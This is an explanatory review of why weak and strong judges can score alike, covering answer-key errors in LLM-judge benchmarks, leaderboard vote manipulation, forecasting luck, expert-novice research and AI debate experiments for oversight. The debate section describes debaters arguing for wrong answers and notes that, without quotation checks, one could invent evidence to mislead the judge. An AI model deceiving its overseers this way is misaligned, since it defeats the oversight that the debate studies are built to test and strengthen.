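Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions, and the weak judge, who is right 70% of the time, makes every one of the key's mistakes. The weak judge scores 70 − 10 + 20 = 80%. The strong judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the key's, so q, the share of questions that both it and the key get wrong, is 2%, and it scores 80 − 10 + 4 = 74%. The true gap of 10 points is measured as −6. More questions would only make the wrong result look more certain. The order reverses whenever q is higher for the weak judge than for the strong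 judge by more than half the true gap.

This can happen when the people who write the labels know less than the strong judge. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, describe a test item in which a document calls a football team "United" and the statement to be checked calls it "Red Devils". A judge who knows that "Red Devils" is Manchester United's nickname can reasonably say that the document supports the statement. An annotator who doesn't know the nickname may label the statement unsupported, and the better-informed judge is then marked wrong.

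Seo and colleagues checked 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. They scored the judges by macro-F1 before and after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items.

| Judge | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous items, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
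| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, scored 0.7 points higher than o1 on the original labels and 4.2 points lower on the corrected ones. It also fell behind two other larger models after the correction. The label errors must have favoured MiniCheck, because random errors should only have reduced o1's lead to about 3 points on the original labels.

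The correction may itself favour o1. To save time, people reviewed an item only if at least one of four large LLMs had disagreed with its label and three further LLM checks had approved the reasoning. Wrong labels that all four models accepted stayed in the data. Two of the four were OpenAI models, and if o1 tends to agree with them, the procedure would find more of the wrong labels that had counted against o1 than of those that had counted in its favour. Because the ambiguous items all came from disagreements between an LLM and the label, the procedure also explains some of the very low scores on them. The reversal is real, but the size of o1's lead is uncertain.

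Answer keys written by models have similar faults. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark that gives LLM judges reference answers written by GPT-4, and found that 15 of the references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as zero, when it is 3.

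The researchers then gave five judge models different kinds of reference and compared their verdicts with those of analysts with finance degrees. Kappa was 0.69 with correct human-written references and 0.21 with wrong ones, because the wrong references made the judges reject correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written ones, so better references let the weaker judge outperform the stronger one.

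In that experiment the references affected only the judges' verdicts, not the analysts' labels. But developers often use such verdicts as labels. A weak judge that also gives the triangle's area as zero would then gain a point, a strong judge that finds the right area would lose one, and a model trained on the labels would learn the mistake.

Strong judges sometimes ignore a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges could recognize a wrong reference and still mark the answer correctly. Lee (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect names and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with the judge model's existing knowledge. If researchers measure how closely a judge follows the reference, a judge that correctly overrules a wrong one will score lower than a judge that lacks the knowledge to detect the error.

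Errors in votes can also be deliberate. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, models can move by up to five places if 10% of votes are of poor quality. Some of these votes came from careless visitors and others from people promoting a particular model. If a tenth of voters choose at random, about 5% of votes are wrong and the gaps between models shrink by a tenth, which should matter only for models that are nearly tied. Votes for a favourite all push in the same direction, so collecting more votes does not help.

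### Chance in the event itself

A proof is correct or incorrect before anybody reads it, but nobody can be sure in advance whether an AI system's business plan will make money. Even a perfect record of the plan's results would partly reflect luck.

If every event in a test has a 60% chance of turning out one way, the best possible judge is right 60% of the time and a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. The gap would also be 10 points if the outcomes were certain but 40% of the labels were wrong, except that researchers could correct the labels. Adding more questions makes the gap easier to detect but doesn't widen it. Researchers who study human experts treat this limit as the predictability of the environment.

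Probabilities are a better way to score such judges. If an event has a true probability θ and a forecaster says p, the expected squared error is

θ(1 − θ) + (p − θ)²

The first term comes from chance and is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of the expected gap. It still makes the gap harder to see in a small sample. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and a strong forecaster says 6% while a weak one says 30%. If the event happens, the strong forecaster's squared error is 0.88 and the weak one's is 0.49, so the weak forecaster looks better. Over many events with a 5% chance, the strong forecaster's average squared error is 0.048 and the weak one's is 0.110.

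What counts as chance also depends on when the judge has to answer. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) classifies evidence that is not yet available as part of the event's uncertainty. A forecaster who follows the news closely has little advantage before the relevant news has happened, but may have a large one a week before the deadline.

### Weak forecasters who win by luck

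Luck matters more in a contest when many people take part. Suppose a strong judge who is right 80% of the time competes with 100 weak judges who are each right 70% of the time, on 50 yes-or-no questions. The strong judge gets 40 right on average and has about a 19% chance of getting 43 or more. If the weak judges' errors are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one of them gets 43 or more. A researcher who picks the winner as the "strong" judge for a later experiment could easily pick a weak one.

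*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring forecasters against a less noisy target than the outcome. To score a forecaster on one question, the method finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the remaining questions, averages their predictions for this question, and measures how far the forecaster's prediction was from that average. Someone who gave 6% to an unlikely event that happened is then compared with an estimate such as 4%, instead of with 100%. The researchers prove that a less noisy target makes the best forecaster more likely to win if forecasters' errors are independent and the distribution of those errors meets some conditions.

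The method was tested on 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and on 304 participants in a US government forecasting programme. In repeated random samples of 5 to 40 questions, the new scores predicted people's errors on ten other questions better than ordinary scores did. Those errors were measured against real outcomes, so the result shows more than agreement among good forecasters.

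The method reduces the effect of luck, but it also penalizes a forecaster who knows something the other good forecasters have missed, because that forecaster's predictions will be far from their average. This makes it a poor way to find the one expert who is right when the rest are wrong, which is also the problem with a shared answer key.

Contests also give people a reason to misstate their beliefs. If most entrants give about the same number, someone who moves to one side of it has a better chance of being closest to the outcome, but a worse expected score. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the best forecasters in their data did something similar. Those forecasters made overly extreme forecasts in the last ten days before a question closed.

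### Bias, information and noise in a forecaster

Satopää and colleagues wanted to know why some forecasters are better than others. They divide a forecaster's performance into three parts and illustrate them with a forecaster who must give the probability of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The squared errors in the table follow from their example.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average squared error |
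|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Thinks that heads has a 60% chance (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Has seen an unrelated toss and takes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same two forecasts equally often, but only the informed one's forecasts change with the outcome.

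In the model, all the relevant evidence about a real event adds up to a number Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster forms an impression of Z\*, called Z. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*. Information is the covariance between Z and Z\*, and noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. The researchers estimate all three from many forecasts of many events, since a single wrong forecast could result from bias, noise or too little information.

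They applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in teams. The table shows how much each part contributed to the superforecasters' advantage 30 days before each question's outcome, as a percentage of the comparison group's average squared error. Each part's share of the total advantage is in brackets.

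| Source of the advantage | Over trained ordinary teams | Over untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 16.9% (51%) | 23.5% (50%) |
| Less bias | 10.0% (30%) | 15.0% (32%) |
| More information | 6.4% (19%) | 8.1% (17%) |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage came from less noise, and less than a fifth came from knowing more about the events. The contribution of bias is the least certain, because the model's estimated probability that they were less biased than the trained teams was only 73%.

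One reason for the large share is that the organisers selected superforecasters for consistently good scores, which very noisy forecasters could hardly achieve. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, although an overconfident person errs in a regular way. The balance also depended on timing, because superforecasters had little more information than ordinary teams sixty days before the outcome, but their lead grew as the date approached.

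### Averaging repeated verdicts

If a weak judge is mainly noisy, asking it several times and combining the verdicts can make up for much of its weakness. For numerical scores with independent noise, the expected squared error of an average of n verdicts is

bias² + (variance of the noise) / n

Collecting more verdicts reduces the noise in verdicts but not the noise in outcomes. The table compares three invented judges who give yes-or-no verdicts and are each right 70% of the time when they answer once.

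| Weak judge | One verdict | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: has a 70% chance of being right on every question | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Mixed: has an 80% chance on three-quarters of the questions and 40% on the rest | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Biased: always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A strong judge who always gives the same verdicts and is right on 80% of questions leads each of the three weak judges by 10 points on single verdicts. After 25 votes, the noisy judge is 18 points ahead of the strong one, the mixed judge has almost caught up, and the biased judge is still 10 points behind. With even more votes, the mixed judge's accuracy falls back towards 75%, because voting makes it reliably wrong on the questions it usually gets wrong. Since the gap on single verdicts is the same for all three, a developer cannot use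 it to choose between collecting more votes and finding a better judge.

Crowds of forecasters resemble the noisy judge. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. This fits the keypress study by DellaVigna and Pope, in which individual online workers were mediocre at ranking the versions but their averaged answers were nearly perfect.

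LLM judges' errors often look more like bias than noise. Krumdick and colleagues used the majority of five runs as each verdict. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair without a reference, its kappa with the analysts was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself but only 0.30 on those it could not. A correct reference raised the 0.30 to 0.83. The researchers don't report results for single runs, so voting may have helped somewhat, but the judge's remaining errors came mostly from missing knowledge, which the reference supplied.

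Asking several models instead of asking one model repeatedly helps only if the models make different mistakes, and the LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch examined often made the same ones.

### Consistent scores mistaken for good judging

Researchers without correct labels sometimes use a reliability statistic to assess a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some of these statistics depend heavily on the answers being judged. One of them, KR-20, comes from educational testing. For a judge who marks each answer against K yes-or-no checklist items, it is

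KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σpₖ(1 − pₖ) / V)

where pₖ is the share of answers that pass item k and V is the variance of the answers' total scores. The statistic is high when answers that pass one item also tend to pass the others. If all the answers are about equally good and pass or fail each item independently, V equals the sum above it and KR-20 is zero, even for a perfect judge.

Zhu built a set of short science answers with known correct labels and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of items. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct labels, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same mediocre score.

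In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got almost the same value (0.451 and 0.457) when the second assessed answers that varied more in quality. Two judges tested on different sets of answers can therefore have different KR-20 values despite equal accuracy, or similar values despite different accuracy.

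Another statistic, the dependability index, can be mistaken for the probability that a judge is right to pass or fail an answer. At four pass marks, Haiku was right 90% to 96% of the time, while its index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74. The index for the correct labels, which are right by definition, ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. Zhu also criticises a paper by Choi and colleagues for treating models as unfit to judge when their reliability is under 0.7. Reliability also depends on how varied the samples are.

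Errors that repeated votes are least likely to fix can even raise KR-20. If Haiku's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. The real errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised it to 0.522. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

Zhu recommends also calculating any reliability statistic on the correct labels, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an item. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so at any given pass mark, more answers would pass under its verdicts than under the correct labels.

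## Studies of human experts and the evidence their tasks offer

Psychologists have compared experts with novices for decades and found a wide gap in some occupations and almost none in others. Chess masters quickly pick out strong moves that mediocre players often don't consider. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced specialists were little or no better at long-term political forecasting than people who read newspapers.

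Cognitive scientists long described experts as superior to novices in nearly every respect, while decision researchers described experts as biased and prone to poor decisions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics, while decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists.

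### Occupations with good and poor experts

Shanteau's review found expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants, among others. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separate the two groups.

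| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge people's behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| Outcomes are fairly predictable | Outcomes are hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The same task recurs | Each case is unique |
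| They get feedback | They get none |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can split the problem into parts | They cannot split it |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear among both the good and the poor performers. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at assessing unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

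A small change in the question can therefore remove the gap. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of a financial analyst. The analyst can be an expert at valuing a company's shares, because earnings, investment and competition are all useful evidence about what the shares are worth now. But future changes in the share price are close to random, because the market has already taken that evidence into account, so the same knowledge is little help in predicting them.

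### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They came from opposite sides of this dispute but agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

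Nurses in newborn intensive care units met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

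Kahneman and Klein argue that political forecasting over many years lacks valid cues. They take experts' consistent failure to beat novices as a sign that the task is impossible, not that the experts are incompetent. Their conclusion is about distant events, and the superforecasters in the US tournament showed that some people forecast better than others on questions with nearer deadlines.

In other occupations the cues exist but the feedback is poor. A manager sees how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected candidates would have done, so they cannot tell whether the hiring criteria work. Feedback can also be misleading. In the early twentieth century, one physician was known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease he had predicted, so more experience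 would only have made him more confident.

Even where experts meet both conditions, they have no advantage on easy questions. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995) describes a chess study in which rated players were no faster than unrated ones at noticing that a king was in check. The positions had few pieces, and the unrated players already had the skill they needed.

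A study can also find no gap between judges because all of them are highly skilled. American football teams assess college players well enough that those they choose early tend to have better careers than those they choose later, and Larrick and Feiler expect any team's staff to beat a group of novices. But no team consistently chooses better than the others, because all of them have invested heavily in scouting. A study that compared only professional scouts would therefore miss the large gap between scouts and the public.

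### Experts who reason differently but predict no better

In 1991, Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed predictions in areas such as university admissions, clinical diagnosis and reoffending. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, they found that training often improves predictions but professional experience often adds nothing. For some types of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students did better than novices, but the professionals did no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

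Howard Garb's larger 1989 review of clinical psychology reached the same conclusion from more than fifty comparisons. The size of the gap in these fields therefore depends on who serves as the weak judge. Comparing veterans with untrained people will show a gap, but comparing them with students who have finished their training probably won't.

Camerer and Johnson found that experts seem to use less information than novices, choose different information for different cases, and combine it by configural rules, in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. For example, a woman hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Poe's poem. A clinician concluded that she imagined dying or leaving her husband, like Lenore in the poem. The raven suggests this only because she knew the poem.

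Such rules are easy to apply and make a good story. They are also easy to invent, because six facts about a person form 15 pairs, and one pair will usually seem to explain what happened. Bolger adds that experts often base these rules on very few cases or on relationships that do not exist. A simple formula that adds up the same facts with fixed weights avoids these mistakes. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with human judgment. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the people in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference.

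Bolger's explanation is kinder to the experts. The formulas often beat them by only a little, which suggests that nobody could do much better with the available evidence. Experts may ignore most of the facts because most don't help. Experts also have an advantage when a rare fact overrides the usual pattern. Meehl's example was a person with regular habits who has just broken a leg, which a formula based on past behaviour would leave out.

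The form of the evidence can also change the gap between weak and strong judges. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors were more accurate when they read the list first, presumably because it drew their attention to signs they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than with the photograph alone, because it mixed relevant signs with irrelevant ones that they would normally have ignored.

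### The lens model equation

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised, separates the effect of the environment from that of the judge. Suppose that an admissions officer predicts students' final grades from their test scores, school marks and essays. A researcher fits one linear formula that predicts the real grades from these cues, and another that predicts the officer's forecasts from the same cues. The correlation r between the forecasts and the real grades is then

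r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Re**, predictability, is the correlation between the real grades and the formula for them. It measures how much the cues can reveal when combined in the best linear way.
- **Rs**, consistency, is the correlation between the officer's forecasts and the formula for those forecasts. It is low if the officer weighs the same cues differently from one day to the next.
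- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the officer gives the cues the right relative weights.
- **C** is the correlation between the parts of the grades and of the forecasts that the formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the officer uses something valid that the formulas miss, such as an interview or a real interaction between two cues.

The equation follows from splitting the grades and the forecasts into two parts each. If we measure both in standard deviations, the part of the grades that the formula predicts has a standard deviation of Re, and the remainder has one of √(1 − Re²). The same holds for the forecasts, with Rs in place of Re. The two predicted parts have a correlation of G, so they contribute G × Re × Rs to r, and the two remainders contribute the other term. Pairing a predicted part with a remainder adds nothing to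 r, because the remainder from a regression is uncorrelated with every cue.

When C is zero, r is the product of G, Re and Rs. The table compares two judges who both weigh the cues correctly (G = 1) but differ in consistency.

| Predictability (Re) | Judge with consistency 0.9 | Judge with consistency 0.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

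The judges are the same in every row, but the gap between them shrinks in proportion to Re. If each judge assesses a separate set of cases, a researcher needs about 110 cases per judge for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.18, but about 2,000 for the gap of 0.08.

By the same equation, judges who reason differently can do equally well. A judge with G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.70 has almost ideal weights but applies them erratically, while one with G = 0.70 and Rs = 0.95 applies poorer weights very consistently. The product is 0.665 in both cases, so the two judges achieve the same r. Overlap between cues can have a similar effect. If grades depend only on school marks, the officer looks only at test scores, and marks and scores correlate at 0.8, then G is still 0.8 even though the officer is using entirely the wrong cue.

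The term "consistency" is misleading when C is not zero, because a judge who uses cues missing from the researcher's list will look inconsistent. If C is 0.5 for the judge with a consistency of 0.7 in the unpredictable environment, the second term adds 0.33 to r, for a total of 0.61, well above the 0.36 of the apparently more consistent judge. An infection nurse could easily look inconsistent in this way to a researcher who had listed only the signs in the textbooks.

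### Results from 259 judgment tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collects lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The average r was 0.55. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same general conclusions. The table gives the 2007 averages by participants' expertise at the start of each study.

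| Participants | Tasks | r | G | Re | Rs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The experts had the lowest average r, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The groups mostly faced different tasks, so this result doesn't show that an expert and a novice would do equally well on the same one. The experts' tasks were less predictable, as measured by Re. If we put the experts' averages into the equation but raise Re to the novices' 0.81, r rises from about 0.48 to 0.51, which closes roughly half of the gap with the novices.

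Many of the novices had also practised their task before the researchers measured them. Most of their tasks came from learning experiments, for which Karelaia and Hogarth used results from the last block of trials. Participants in such experiments practised for about 100 trials on average, and their r rose from 0.41 to 0.59. Students who have just practised an artificial task are therefore a poor comparison for experts at an unpredictable real one.

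When Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for predictability and C, expertise had no significant effect on r or on matching, but experts were more consistent. The experts' higher C suggests they also used information or combinations of cues that the formulas missed. Part of the difference in C may be artificial, because many laboratory papers did not report C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases.

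Another result supports the idea that experts know something extra. Researchers can replace a judge with the formula for that judge's own forecasts, which applies the same weights every time. In Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study of 29 clinicians, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this replacement would raise r by an average of 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. A formula removes an expert's inconsistency but also discards whatever the expert knows beyond the listed cues, and for the experts the loss nearly cancelled the gain.

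Predictability mattered less to these results than Kahneman and Klein's argument might suggest. Across all the tasks, r correlated 0.40 with Re, compared with 0.52 with consistency and 0.77 with matching. But most of these tasks were fairly predictable, with an average Re of 0.79, and few resembled long-term political forecasting. In the field studies, people were also more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), but the laboratory studies showed no link. If predictability makes real experts more consistent, it improves their accuracy both directly and through consistency, and the gap should grow faster with predictability than the table of two judges implies.

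Judges can also perform similarly when a task is highly predictable. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, studied forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed, and accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. All of them were professionals with access to good cues, so the small gap between them means they were all good.

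The learning experiments complicate Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people performed better when told the outcome of each case, but people did perform better when told how the cues relate to the outcome. One outcome is little evidence about a weak cue, and 100 cases are few compared with the thousands of hours that chess masters practice. Many experts also don't have to discover the cues themselves. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anybody. This would explain why training improves clinical judgment when experience doesn't, and it means a good explanation of the cues can close a gap fairly quickly. Researchers turned what they had learned from the infection nurses into a course for new ones.

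### Lies, personalities and partly structured problems

Some researchers have looked for differences between individuals instead of comparing experts with novices. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo analysed 247 samples of people who judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and without special aids. Such judges average about 54% correct. Individual scores vary widely, but a score based on a few statements depends heavily on luck. If everybody has the same 54% chance of being right on each of 20 statements, their scores will have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and the best of 100 people will score about 80%.

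Bond and DePaulo subtracted the variation that chance would produce from the spread in people's lie-detection accuracy, which left a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed others than in how well they told lies from truth, and their verdicts depended most on how credible the speaker seemed. The gap between good and bad judges is tiny because nearly everyone is close to guessing. The result does not cover investigators who can check a story against documents or other witnesses, because they have better evidence.

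Personality is easier to judge, at least in some people. Earlier research had found little difference between good and bad judges of personality. In *Reassessing the Good Judge of Personality* (2019), Katherine Rogers and Jeremy Biesanz argued that a good judge needs a readable person, one whose behaviour gives usable signs of their character. They found that good judges had a clear advantage with readable people but little with others. Averaging over everyone can hide this advantage. For example, if a good judge leads by 0.20 on a quarter of people and by nothing on the rest, the average lead is only 0.05.

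Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The Moderating Effects of Problem Characteristics on Experts' and Novices' Judgments*, predicted that experts would have the largest advantage on moderately structured problems, so more help from the evidence would not always widen the gap. Novices can see what to do on a very structured problem, and even experts don't know what to do on a completely unstructured one. In their experiment with a complex and fairly unstructured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative facts than novices and assessed non-numerical facts more consistently. Experts were also more confident, and their judgments were more accurate and closer together.

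Spence and Brucks then added structure to the task or removed it. In their abstract, they report support for the prediction when they added structure but mention no matching result for removing it, so the evidence for a peak at intermediate structure is stronger on the more structured side.

We can reconcile these results by distinguishing between having evidence and knowing how to use it. A readable person gives off more signs, which a good judge can interpret and a poor judge may still miss. Added structure shows novices which signs matter, as the written list did for the trainee doctors. The gap between strong and weak judges should therefore be widest where evidence is plentiful but nobody has pointed out the important parts.

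### Whether expertise creates its own good conditions

Shanteau's list may be partly circular. Experts invent measuring instruments, agree on terms, break problems into parts and design decision aids, and Shanteau then counts the results as features of tasks that experts do well. Early steelmakers had poor measurements and little theory, so their work would have fitted the right-hand column of the table, while modern metallurgy fits the left. Shanteau accepted that fields move from one column to the other as they improve.

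This circularity is a serious problem for only some items on the list. Common decision aids and agreement among experts are largely products of expertise, so they can hardly explain where it came from. Other items don't depend on expertise. A fair coin is unpredictable even to an expert, and a grain inspector's samples would stay the same even if nobody had ever learned to grade them. The weather study also offers some evidence that is not circular, because Stewart and colleagues could use differences between the temperature and precipitation forecasting tasks to predict differences in accuracy.

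Predictability can look more objective than it is, because researchers calculate Re from the cues they know about, and experts may later discover others. Before anyone had written down the nurses' signs, a calculation from the textbook signs would have made infections seem less predictable than they were. A low Re therefore shows that the known cues are weak but does not prove that a better judge is impossible. The circularity does little harm when the aim is only to find where experts have an advantage today, since the list still describes those tasks, but it matters more when the aim is to show that a field will never have real experts.

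### Experts chosen by their credentials

Many studies that found no expert advantage chose their experts by job title, qualifications or reputation. Camerer and Johnson defined an expert as someone with experience making predictions in a field and some professional or social credentials. Larrick and Feiler object that an astrologer could meet such a standard, and they reserve the word for people who can repeat their superior performance. By their definition, if a study's "experts" predict no better than novices, the study included no experts.

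Studies that choose experts by their credentials can miss a gap in skill. If a third of licensed practitioners are 15 points more accurate than novices and the rest are no better, the average lead is only 5 points, which a small study would probably miss. Bolger notes that many studies used very small samples because experts are rare, busy and sometimes worried about their status. The expert tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis averaged 13 judges each. A comparison of 13 experts with 13 novices has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 times the standard deviation between judges. Some studies also gave experts artificial tasks outside their normal work, where their skill may not have applied.

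However, choosing experts by performance would answer a different question. Patients and employers usually see only credentials, so they need to know whether credentialed people judge better, and a study that excluded every unsuccessful clinician beforehand could not show this. The objection also doesn't explain why chess masters and weather forecasters do well while stockbrokers do badly, unless credentials in finance are a weaker sign of skill than credentials in meteorology. They may well be, but probably because a profession cannot identify its best members when nobody predicts reliably.

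Past success is also an unreliable criterion, because weak forecasters can win by luck. Kahneman and Klein add that such winners tend to become overconfident, and that finance offers many examples. To guard against luck, a researcher can choose the best performers on one set of cases and compare them with novices on another. Their lead will disappear on the new cases if it came from luck, but should mostly remain if it came from skill.

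## Debate experiments with weak and strong judges

Debaters can help a judge assess AI answers because each debater gains by pointing out evidence for its own side and mistakes on the other. Whether this closes the gap between a weak judge and a strong one depends partly on why the weak judge is weaker. A judge who lacks information, such as the contents of a document, mainly needs someone to pass it on truthfully. A judge who has all the material but lacks the skill to assess it must still work out which arguments are sound.

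### Judges who cannot see the text

The early experiments used questions about long stories. According to Kenton and colleagues, in 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposite answers in one or two turns, which did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge but let the debaters read it and quote from it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a judge who has not read the story represents the non-expert and one who has read it represents the expert, and the hope is that a debate will bring the non-expert up to the expert's level. Debates between skilled people helped judges who had not read the story, but debates between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 did not.

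In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got clear gains from model debaters. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. A program marked whether each quotation was genuine, and the researchers told judges to trust only the genuine ones.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the story |
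|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The language model scored about 44 points lower without the story, and debate reduced that gap to about 17. For people, debate reduced the gap from 29 points to 1, measured against the 89% scored by people with the story, but the true remaining gap was probably larger. The 89% comes from an earlier group of readers who were tested on all the hard questions in the dataset. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so people with the story would probably have scored higher on them. If they had scored 100%, the remaining gap would be 12 points.

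Human judges usually got a question wrong after a debate because the debater defending the right answer made a weak case, often with poorly chosen quotations. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from information the judge never saw. The judge's skill also mattered, since GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5.

This result depends on the check on quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They also note that their strong and weak models differ only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better than the people who oversee them.

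Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of weakness in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three of the nine tasks, the questions were about an article that only the debaters could see. Debate made three of the judges more accurate than they were alone or after consultancy. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did no better after a debate than alone.

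Even so, every judge did best with the article itself, so developers should give the judge the missing document when they can. Debate is useful for an information gap when the judge cannot read the source, for instance because there is too much of it.

### Judges who see the same question as the debaters

The other six tasks had no hidden article. Five were text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, and the sixth used images. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate. On the images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

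Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. The two judges in between are the best test of oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. With 640 text questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

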